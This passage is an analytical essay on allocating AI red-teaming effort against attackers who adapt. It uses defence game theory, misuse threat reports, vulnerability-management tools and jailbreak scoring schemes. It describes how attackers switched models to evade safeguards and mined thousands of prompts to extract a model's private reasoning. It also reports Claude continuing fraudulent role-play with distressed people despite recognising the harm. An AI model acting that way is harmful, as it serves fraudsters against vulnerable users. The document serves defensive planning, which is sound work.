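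Suppose, for example, that a defender has 40 days of work to divide between two sites. An incident would cause 100 units of harm at site A and 80 at site B, and each day of work at a site reduces the harm there by one unit. If incidents happen by chance, and 60 per cent of them happen at A, a day at A prevents 0.6 units on average and a day at B prevents 0.4. These averages stay the same however many days the defender has already spent at each site, so all 40 days should go to A.

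An attacker who sees that plan will go to B and cause 80 units of harm. The defender can do better by moving days from A to B until both are equally bad. If A gets x days, this happens when:

100 − x = 80 − (40 − x), so x = 30

| How the defender divides 40 days | Harm at A | Harm at B | Average harm from a chance incident | Harm if an attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at A | 60 | 80 | 68 | 80 |
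| 30 at A, 10 at B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| In proportion to starting harm (22 and 18) | 78 | 62 | 71.6 | 78 |

The proportional division does worse than the 30–10 split against both chance and an attacker.

The 30–10 split applies maximin to sites instead of people. Harsanyi objected that maximin treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. That objection is much weaker here, because an attacker who knows the defences will cause the worst outcome on purpose.

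The contrast is smaller when returns diminish, because a defender then has reason to spread resources even against chance. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, use the same exponential formula as the worked example. Against chance, their defender equalises marginal returns, which depend on how likely each target is to be attacked. Against a fully strategic attacker, the defender equalises the loss an attack would cause at each defended target and ignores past attack rates, because the attacker will change them.

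They apply this to 47 American urban areas and the $675 million that the US government gave them for security in 2004. They assume that each $100 million spent in a city cuts an attack's chance of success to 37 per cent of what it was. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker is strategic, the best plan gives New York $298 million, Chicago $171 million and San Francisco $100 million. Washington and Los Angeles get about $50 million each, Philadelphia gets half a million, and the other 41 areas get nothing. New York actually got $47 million, or 7 per cent of the money, although it accounted for more than half of the estimated property losses.

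Shan and Zhuang also calculate what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker. In their main tests, planning for a strategic attacker was at least as good as planning for a non-strategic one unless the chance of a non-strategic attacker was above 73 per cent. When they varied the budget, this threshold stayed above 58 per cent, though they say it can fall below half in extreme cases. A developer who doesn't know whether misusers will adapt should therefore usually plan as if they will.

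### Attackers who work harder, or give up

An attacker can also change how much effort they put in. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, find that more defence can increase or reduce that effort. The attacker may work harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or do less because attacking has become less worthwhile.

A simple formula shows both effects:

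chance of success = attacker's effort / (attacker's effort + defence)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 units of effort to the attacker. Against a defence of d, the attacker gains most from an effort of 10√d − d.

| Defence | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

When defence rises from 9 to 25, the attacker works harder, so the chance of success falls only to 50 per cent. With unchanged effort, it would have fallen to 46 per cent. When defence rises from 25 to 64, the attacker eases off, and the chance falls to 20 per cent instead of 28. At 100, the attacker is deterred because the attack is no longer worth making.

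Most red-team tests can't show how attackers would respond to a repair, because they hold the attacker's effort fixed. Gray Swan, for example, allowed fifteen attempts per injection. A repair that halves the success rate over fifteen attempts may achieve less if criminals respond by making fifty, and more if they give up.

### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

Attackers and defenders often value targets differently. A fraudster cares about the money, while the developer also cares about the victim's distress. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that a defender who moves first should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the defender values other targets more. If several targets are then equally good for the attacker, the defender can steer the attack to the one that hurts the defender least by adding a tiny amount of extra defence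 to the others.

That advice requires knowing what the attacker wants. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes a model built with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson in which the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. The attacker sees the defences and picks one target. Strengthening one target therefore makes an attack on another more likely, so the defender can make a target too secure.

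Suppose a successful attack on one product would cause 100 units of harm, and attacks on it work half the time whatever the developer does. A successful attack on a second product would cause 20 units. If attacks on the second product work one time in ten, perhaps nine attackers in ten will choose the first, and the average harm per attack is 45.2 units. If attacks on the second product worked four times in ten and four attackers in ten chose it, the average would fall to 33.2 units.

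A developer should be very reluctant to act on this, because the 20 units fall on real people, and weakening their protection to draw attackers away from others would use them as decoys. A milder and more acceptable lesson is that when one product is already well protected, the next day of testing may do more good elsewhere, even if testers could still find faults in the first.

Bier also finds that leaving a low-value target undefended can be the best choice. Congress had guaranteed every US state at least 0.75 per cent of certain security grants, and Bier argues that such spending can cause harm by diverting attacks to more valuable targets. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would leave a small language group unprotected if attackers had little to gain from targeting it.

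In Bier's model, a single defender does better than separate owners who each protect one target, because separate owners have no reason to care about attacks they deflect onto others. Product teams with their own red-teaming budgets could have the same problem. The single defender also does better by publicising its defences, since visible protection steers attackers away. But this assumes that the defender has already balanced its defences. If a developer had never tested in Amharic, publicising its defences would only show attackers that weakness.

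Attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two possible attacks, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Since B looks like the better choice for the attacker, a standard risk analysis puts the whole defence there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it won't, and the attacker will then try A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000:

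0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

This kind of research is unusually easy with an AI model, because anyone with an account can try a request and see what happens. A developer's estimate of which attack is most likely may therefore be out of date as soon as attackers have run their own tests. Brown and Cox recommend considering all the attack probabilities that the attacker's research might produce, and choosing the plan whose worst result is least bad.

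### Should a defender act at random?

Security researchers also suggest making defences unpredictable to counter an attacker who studies them. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a plan and the attacker then responds. The plan can include random choices, so the attacker may know the odds but not what the defender will do on a given day.

Suppose one guard protects two doors, with goods worth 100 behind the first and 50 behind the second. If the guard always stands at the first door, a thief takes the 50. If the guard picks a door at random each time, choosing the first two-thirds of the time, the thief can expect only about 33 from either door. Shan and Zhuang mention computer systems that use this principle to plan random patrols for air transport security.

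Random choices are less useful for red teaming than for placing guards, because a developer can divide 40 tester-days between two areas, while a guard can't stand at two doors at once. Defenders in Powell's and Bier's models can also divide their resources finely, and they don't have to randomise. Repairs also stay in place after the testers leave, and attackers can discover them by trying the model. Randomness is more useful when attackers can't observe the work and the developer can't spread it over everything, for example when a few human reviewers can read only some of today's suspicious conversations.

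### Four routes to the same misuse

In the worked example, the division that prevents the most expected harm gives misuse 126 of the 400 days, and the formula predicts that misuse will fall from 4,000 units to 1,136. Suppose nearly all misuse now happens by one route, but attackers could cause the same harm by three others that work equally well. Each route needs its own repairs, and switching costs the attackers nothing. The harm then depends on the weakest route:

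misuse harm = 4,000 × exp(−days on the least-tested route/100)

If the developer spends all 126 days on the route attackers currently use, they move to another route and misuse stays at 4,000 units. A test of the repaired route would still show a 72 per cent improvement. If the developer instead divides the time evenly, each route gets 31.5 days and misuse falls to about 2,920 units.

That is better, but 126 days is no longer the right amount. Since the developer has to work on all four routes at once, misuse responds to testing only a quarter as fast as everyday advice does. The first day spent on misuse prevents about 10 units of harm instead of 40. Dividing the whole budget again gives this result:

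| Plan | General adults | Rarely tested language | Users in crisis | Misuse | Misuse left (units) | Total harm left (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misuse days on one route | 218 | 0 | 57 | 126 | 4,000 | 7,272 |
| Misuse days spread over four routes | 218 | 0 | 57 | 126 | 2,920 | 6,191 |
| Whole budget divided again | 245 | 14 | 84 | 57 | 3,465 | 6,065 |

Because attackers can switch targets, the best share for misuse drops by more than half, and speakers of the rarely tested language get testing days for the first time. Tester-days should go where they prevent harm, and attackers can undo most of what testers achieve against misuse. Many people would expect misuse to get a larger share instead, because they think an intelligent enemy deserves more attention than an accident.

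The effect grows with the number of routes. Misuse gets about 120 days with two routes, about 21 with five, and none with six or more. In a related result from Bier's model, as the number of places to defend grows, a defender can lower the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets stays limited.

Spreading the days this way is also fairly safe if the developer has misjudged the attackers. If some never switch routes but are already scattered evenly over the four, dividing the misuse days equally is still best and leaves the same harm. If they never switch and all use one route, spreading the days is worse than working on that route alone, which would have cut misuse to 1,136 units.

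#### One repair for every route

The conclusion changes if a single repair works against all four routes. The developer might train the model to recognise the harmful result however someone asks for it, or restrict access to the ability that every route depends on. If this repair takes the same time as an ordinary one, misuse goes back to 126 days and 1,136 units. Even a general repair that takes almost four times as long is better than four separate repairs. Testers who find one successful attack should ask what it has in common with others before they fix that particular prompt.

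#### Repairs that deter

Deterrence can also justify more testing for misuse. Suppose attackers give up once their best route works less than 70 per cent as well as it did at the start. The developer can reach that point by testing each route for about 36 days, or 143 days in total, and misuse then falls to zero. The other 257 days of testing reduce the remaining harm to about 3,470 units, compared with 6,065 under the best plan without deterrence.

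If the developer follows this plan and the attackers don't give up, total harm is about 6,270 units. The developer therefore risks about 200 units of extra harm for a chance to prevent about 2,600, so the plan is worth trying if the chance of deterrence is more than about 7 per cent. Stopping halfway would be a mistake, because the extra benefit comes only from reaching the threshold. In practice, nobody knows where the threshold is, and it will be very different for a state intelligence service than for a casual attacker.

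### Who misuses AI models, and for what?

The choice between these plans depends on who the attackers are, and the main public evidence about them comes from developers' own threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. They used Claude for computer intrusions, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, weapons development and distillation, which here means secretly copying a model's abilities by training another model on its replies.

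Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". They show what kinds of attacker exist but not how common each kind is. Except in one distillation case, none of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is consistent with good safeguards pushing attackers towards weaker models, but newer models have also had less time to attract misuse.

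The figures on computer attacks are better. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent used AI to prepare malicious software, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the first and second halves of the year.

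In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a longer account of the same research, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to that rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts that Anthropic banned. The percentages also leave out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, so a developer who tested only against experts would miss many of the people who could do serious damage with a model's help.

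Much of the misuse OpenAI reports is fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Another group pretended to be lawyers who could recover fraud victims' money. OpenAI could not verify how much either group stole, because its main evidence was what the scammers typed. In August 2026, OpenAI banned another Cambodian network that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

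Other attackers want political influence. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one that used fake journalists. The Russian operation set up a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work seems to have come from local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Better safeguards in ChatGPT would have done little to prevent that part of the operation.

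None of these reports estimates the total harm from misuse, so they can't provide a real figure to replace the invented 4,000 units in the worked example. Software defenders have statistical forecasts of which flaws attackers will exploit next, but AI developers have published nothing comparable for misuse.

### Do attackers really switch?

The reports contain direct evidence of switching. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

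Attackers also do the kind of research that worries Brown and Cox. One lab trying to extract Claude's private reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different approach. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the lab then ran a much larger campaign using the few approaches that had worked. A developer who looked only at the average failure rate in that trial would have thought the defences were strong.

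These companies are better organised than most misusers, and copying a model is different from defrauding a pensioner. But switching models takes little organisation, because others are easy to find. In September 2026, the data company Scale AI sent 1,849 prompts seeking help with computer attacks to six models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave usable offensive help 44 per cent of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16 per cent of the time, and two did so less than 1 per cent of the time. A language model judged the replies, and each test was a single exchange, so the gap may differ in longer attacks.

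When attackers switch like this, a developer has to decide whether to count only the harm done through its own model or also the harm done through other companies' models. When OpenAI's model refused to help plan an influence campaign against Japan's prime minister, the people behind the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. In the four-route example, the first day spent on misuse prevents about 10 units of harm. If half of that harm happens anyway through another company's model, the day prevents only 5 units overall. One more day on any of the other three routes would prevent more than that, so misuse would get no days.

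A developer could reasonably object that it has a special responsibility for harm done with its own product, which justifies some testing that the calculation alone would not. But the developer should then admit that it is spending part of the budget to avoid being involved in harm, as well as to reduce harm overall. The discount is also smaller when the developer's model is much more capable than the alternatives, because an attacker who has to use a weaker model may fail.

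Strict safeguards can also block legitimate users. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students and defenders. If a repair makes the model refuse them, defenders lose a useful tool, while attackers can switch to an open-weight model. Scale AI therefore counts a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. A red-teaming budget for misuse has to include tests of harmless requests, so each day of work on a route is somewhat less productive than the worked example assumes.

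### When the neglected population is the easiest target

Security and concern for the worst-protected people can both be reasons to test a neglected language. If a model's safeguards are weak in Amharic, an attacker may be able to use Amharic to get help with harming people who don't speak it. The number of Amharic speakers then hardly matters, because the weakness endangers everyone the attacker wants to harm.

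Suppose the rarely tested language is one of the four routes to misuse, and the same days of testing there also uncover bad everyday advice. The best plan then gives about 24 days to each route, 232 to general adults and 71 to users in crisis. The language gets its 24 days even though its speakers get no extra weight for being worse off. Total harm falls to about 5,890 units, compared with 6,065 when the two kinds of testing are separate. This is a favourable case, since a tester looking for bad medical advice won't always find a gap in the safeguards against fraud, but the two kinds of testing can at least share translators and reviewers.

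Speakers of the neglected language can also become the victims. Suppose a fraudster who contacts English speakers succeeds with one in 1,000 and takes $2,000 from each victim, or $2 per person contacted. Among speakers of the neglected language, the fraudster succeeds with five in 1,000 but takes only $300 from each victim, or $1.50 per person contacted. A developer who applies maximin to the risk of being defrauded would protect speakers of the neglected language first, because they are five times as likely to become victims. A developer who considers only whom the fraudster will target would start with English speakers, because the fraudster makes more per contact from them.

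If better safeguards then halve the fraudster's success in English, the return there drops to $1 and the fraudster moves to the other language. Speakers of that language are now both the worst protected and the most profitable to target, so both approaches would give them the next tester-day. Protecting the larger group has also made the smaller one less safe than before, so the developer has a stronger duty to act than it would towards people it simply hadn't helped yet.

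Language used to protect some communities from foreign fraud, because a scammer had to speak it well. That protection is getting weaker. The Cambodian network used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. It still chose its victims partly for their money, advertising to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The FBI warned that the fake lawyers instead targeted vulnerable people, especially the elderly, and exploited their wish to get lost money back quickly. Attackers therefore prefer the worst-protected group only when its weakness makes up for what it lacks in wealth or size.

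The failures that harm users in crisis mostly don't benefit an attacker. Nobody makes money when a chatbot fails to offer a suicidal teenager a hotline, so a plan based only on attackers would miss that failure. But deceiving people in distress can be profitable. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and some of the recipients disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The operators' instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and Claude continued the role-play even in a few cases where its reasoning identified the harm. Clinicians and fraud specialists would need to test for this together, since each group could easily assume it was the other's responsibility.

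To check whether attackers are likely to use a neglected language, a developer can translate a misuse test such as Scale AI's into that language and compare the results with those in English. If a model gives harmful help in 1 per cent of cases in English and 20 per cent in Amharic, the developer has reason to test in Amharic even if it has only a few thousand Amharic-speaking users, because attackers have reason to switch to it.

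## What can vulnerability management teach about what to fix first?

AI developers can't yet forecast which weaknesses attackers will use next. Software security teams have better data because they have spent more than two decades recording flaws, scoring them and watching which ones attackers exploit. They call this work vulnerability management.

### More flaws than anyone can patch

Most publicly known software flaws have an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, and security teams usually call the flaw itself "a CVE". KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

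No organisation can patch every flaw as soon as it appears, because staff have to check that a patch doesn't break anything, and installing it may mean shutting a system down. But attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, about 1.4 per cent according to VulnCheck. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October 2026 release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited just one. A team that could predict which flaws attackers will exploit would avoid most of its patching work.

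### What four tools measure

The oldest of the main tools is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. According to the security training organisation SANS, the core questions are how bad exploitation would be, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and how it would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. But a flaw that scores 9.8 can go unexploited in obscure software while criminals carry out ransomware attacks using one that scores 6.5.

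The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its statistical model uses information such as the flaw's age, the vendor, published attack code and online mentions. The scores change daily. They don't account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences a particular organisation has.

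The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have definitely used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains it.

CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and then developed a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). In CISA's version, an organisation assesses whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. These answers determine which of four responses to take, from "Track" (monitor the flaw) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). The same flaw can therefore be urgent in a hospital's ventilator network but routine in a cinema's booking system.

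| Tool | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How bad exploitation would be | Whether anyone will exploit the flaw |
| EPSS | How likely exploitation is within 30 days | How much damage it would do |
| CISA's catalogue | Whether exploitation has happened | Attacks that are still to come or that nobody noticed |
| SSVC | How urgently one organisation should act | The order of flaws that get the same instruction |

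US federal policy on which flaws to fix first has moved from severity towards context. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, replaced CVSS-based patching rules with SSVC. It also warns that the data SSVC needs about each flaw is still incomplete, and recommends combining all four tools with knowledge of the organisation's own systems.

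### Severity against prediction

Three measures show how well a patching strategy works. Effort is the share of all published CVEs that the strategy selects for patching. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it selects. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that attackers go on to exploit.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two patching strategies on about 239,000 CVEs, using the exploitation recorded over the following 30 days. One is to patch every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The other is to patch every CVE above an EPSS threshold, set to give roughly the same coverage.

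| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

The severity strategy requires patching about 121,000 flaws, while EPSS covers a similar share of exploited flaws by patching about 14,000. Both strategies miss a quarter of the flaws that attackers use. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing by CVSS severity no better than choosing at random. The patching figures suggest that CVSS does better than that, since picking half of all flaws at random would cover only about half of the exploited ones, but severity is still a weak guide.

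When the budget is fixed, comparing methods at the same amount of work is more useful. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) evaluated EPSS version 3 this way. Patching the most severe flaws covered 33.5 per cent of exploited flaws, while patching the flaws EPSS scored highest covered 90.4 per cent for about the same amount of work.

Version 5 came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version raised the model's ranking score from 0.514 to 0.633 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1, and random guesses would score about 0.025. The announcement gives no new figures for effort, coverage or efficiency.

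Empirical Security produces the EPSS scores and sells services based on them, so it has an interest in the comparison. The results also depend on which attacks its data sources detect. If criminals exploit a flaw only in small clinics that have no sensors, the evaluation counts the flaw as unexploited. CERT/CC criticised an earlier version of EPSS for its opaque process and its reliance on donated data. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole eightfold difference in effort, but EPSS may work less well for organisations that the data sources rarely cover.

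EPSS predicts whether anyone will exploit a flaw, not how often, so copying it directly would not be enough to divide a red-teaming budget. In the worked example, each month about 8,200 general adults get harmful everyday advice and about 16 users in crisis get harmful replies. Both failures are almost certain to happen at least once in 30 days, so both would score close to 100 per cent. An EPSS-style forecast would be more useful within the misuse row, for example to predict which of 200 known jailbreaks criminals will start using.

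### NIST stops analysing every flaw

In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to decide which flaws its analysts should spend time on. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which takes in CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products, a process NIST calls enrichment. Many organisations rely on these details to tell whether a flaw affects them and how serious it is.

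NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but received about 48,000. It already had a backlog dating from early 2024. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

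From 15 April, NIST gave priority to CVEs that met at least one of three criteria, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out:

1. The flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. NIST aims to enrich these within one day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026).
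2. The flaw affects software that the US federal government uses.
3. The flaw affects critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it. This includes operating systems, web browsers, identity systems, network protection and backup tools, along with some of the components they depend on.

All other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "Not Scheduled". It gave the same label to every backlogged CVE from before 1 March 2026, and may return to these if it has time. None of them was in CISA's catalogue, because NIST had always enriched CVEs in the catalogue first. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE had supplied one. It now reanalyses a changed record only if the change matters to the enrichment.

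NIST acknowledged that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE", so anyone can email NIST to request enrichment, and NIST reviews and schedules these requests "as resources allow". Help Net Security questioned how quickly that would happen. Relying on submitters' scores is another weakness, because the submitter may be the company that made the faulty product and may want the flaw to look minor.

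Complaints about vulnerability databases have continued. In December 2026, the blog post *VDB Woes* (Rants of Deranged Squirrel, 2026) listed their most common problems as slow updates, conflicting information and missing flaws. In October, Empirical Security found at least 1,983 publicly known flaws that had reserved CVE numbers but no CVE record, so tools that read the official list missed them. In August, NIST asked for advice on rebuilding its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST sent out 30 questions and wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated".

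The April change was still an improvement in one respect. Before it, a growing backlog already left some flaws without analysis, but nobody had announced which ones or why. Now a software maker can look up a flaw in its product, see that NIST hasn't scheduled it for analysis and ask for a review. This partly meets the fair-process conditions that Daniels and Sabin set for health agencies.

### When finding flaws becomes cheap

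The number of new CVEs has since grown faster than almost anyone expected. In February 2026, the security association FIRST forecast about 50,000 for the year, and a Cisco engineer forecast 70,135. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. If NIST repeated its record pace of 2025, it could enrich at most 42 per cent of the CVEs that had arrived by mid-November.

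Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to people searching for flaws with AI. Little of it comes directly from Anthropic's Glasswing programme, since VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, less than half a per cent of the total. The rest came from many other researchers and companies. Security researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

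It is less clear how much exploitation has grown. Talos found that published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year while additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37 per cent, which would mean the exploited share fell by about a third. VulnCheck found a stable share, which would mean the number of exploited flaws doubled. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate a share. It notes that published CVEs increased partly because more organisations can now issue them, and that catalogues date a flaw by when they listed it, not by when attacks began. Either way, a team that let its workload grow in line with reported flaws would spend most of the extra time on flaws that attackers ignore.

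Automated attackers could cause the same problem in AI red teaming. If each finding takes an hour to review, 10,000 findings take 1,250 eight-hour days, three times the whole budget in the worked example. A developer who buys more automated attacks without reserving days for review and repair will end up with a backlog like NIST's.

### Waiting for proof of harm

A listing in CISA's catalogue is the strongest evidence a security team can have that a flaw matters, and NIST was right to put it first. But a flaw can be listed only after someone has used it in an attack. The delay can be harmful even when defenders know about the flaw. In one case that Google studied, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Within a week, five more groups were exploiting it.

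Waiting would be much worse for users in crisis. The worked example has 200 grave harms a year before testing. If a developer tested for harmful crisis replies only after confirming a case, and the confirmation took a month, about 16 more people would suffer grave harm in the meantime. Proof of harm is therefore a good reason to move a problem to the front of the queue, but it shouldn't be a condition for entering the queue, because harms to people who don't complain, or whom a detector misses, might never be proven.

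AI developers have an advantage over most software companies in detecting whether someone has already exploited a flaw. People use a hosted AI model through the developer's servers, so when a tester finds a new jailbreak, staff can search earlier conversations for signs of its use. A company that sells software for customers to install usually can't see attacks on their machines. Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, and they can rarely tell from the logs what happened to a victim after the conversation ended.

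### Who falls outside the criteria?

NIST chose its criteria to find flaws with "the greatest potential for widespread impact". A flaw in a booking program used by 300 rural clinics would meet none of the three criteria until somebody exploited it, even if it exposed every patient's records. The clinics are also less able than a bank to analyse the flaw themselves. They could email NIST, but only if someone at the clinics knew about the flaw and understood why it mattered.

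The criteria also benefit small users. The clinics run ordinary operating systems and browsers, and many attackers will get in through those. Repairs to an AI model can likewise carry over to smaller groups, but this doesn't help with faults that affect only those groups. A developer who copied NIST's rules might test the main product in its most common languages, and the products that governments buy, and never find the failures that occur only in Amharic.

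SSVC handles this better, because it considers what a system is for and what would happen to the public if it failed. A chatbot on a suicide helpline would rank high on public well-being impact even if it had few users. But each organisation answers SSVC's questions for itself, so a developer that doesn't know who uses its model will answer them badly.

### What AI failures lack

Vulnerability management depends on shared identifiers, consistent reporting and open severity ratings, which AI developers mostly don't have. If two researchers find the same software flaw, they can usually trace it to the same faulty code and use one CVE number. Two jailbreaks with entirely different wording may exploit the same weakness in a model, and two that look alike may not, so nobody knows how to count them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper describes inconsistent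 reporting channels, non-disclosure agreements that keep findings from the public, and companies that rate the severity of reports in private despite having an incentive to understate it.

AI models also lack an equivalent of the software patch, which usually removes the faulty code for good. When researchers reported a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Resilient Cyber. The classifier may not block variations of the technique, however. Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof rules out a permanent fix for jailbreaks in general, but repairs could still make the remaining ones very hard to find.

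The third gap is in exploitation records. EPSS could learn to predict attacks because its data sources record exploitation of about 12,000 flaws a month. AI developers usually don't mention in their threat reports which jailbreak, if any, the attacker used. Without a large set of failures marked "used" or "not used", nobody can train an EPSS for AI or check whether it works.

### Do AI scoring schemes help?

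Existing scores for software vulnerabilities don't work well for AI. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated threats to language models with CVSS and with an older risk rating from OWASP, a non-profit that sets software security standards. Most kinds of jailbreak were rated equally severe, because the scores were based on features that the jailbreaks had in common. Six threats were critical by OWASP's rating and none were by CVSS. Several groups have therefore designed scores for AI.

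In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with computer attacks. It adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can attackers find it?

The result is a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0, whatever its other qualities.

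Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get level 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale would also have been relevant in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to place export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same things without the jailbreak.

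Comparing a jailbreak with what else is available makes sense for a single company, since attackers can switch models, but it works badly for the industry as a whole. If five companies' models share the same weakness, each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because attackers could use the other four, even though attackers would lose the ability if all five fixed it. The scale also excludes fraud and scams that don't involve hacking, which make up much of the misuse OpenAI reports.

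0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, uses a formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility + 0.3 × danger)

Flexibility is how well the jailbreak works across subjects, and danger is how harmful the resulting replies are. Suppose one jailbreak affects one vendor in five and one model in ten, with a flexibility of 0 and a danger of 1. It scores 3.65. Another works on every model and subject but produces only mildly harmful replies, with a danger of 0.1, and scores 7.3, twice as much. The score is reasonable for ranking techniques by how widely they work, but a developer who used it to allocate testing days could put a jailbreak that works everywhere and does little harm ahead of one that gets somebody killed.

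OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System is a broader scheme for AI agents. Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS score and adjusts it for ten factors that can make an agent more dangerous. This addresses one of Resilient Cyber's objections to scoring jailbreaks in isolation, that the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that controls a company's systems than in a customer service chatbot.

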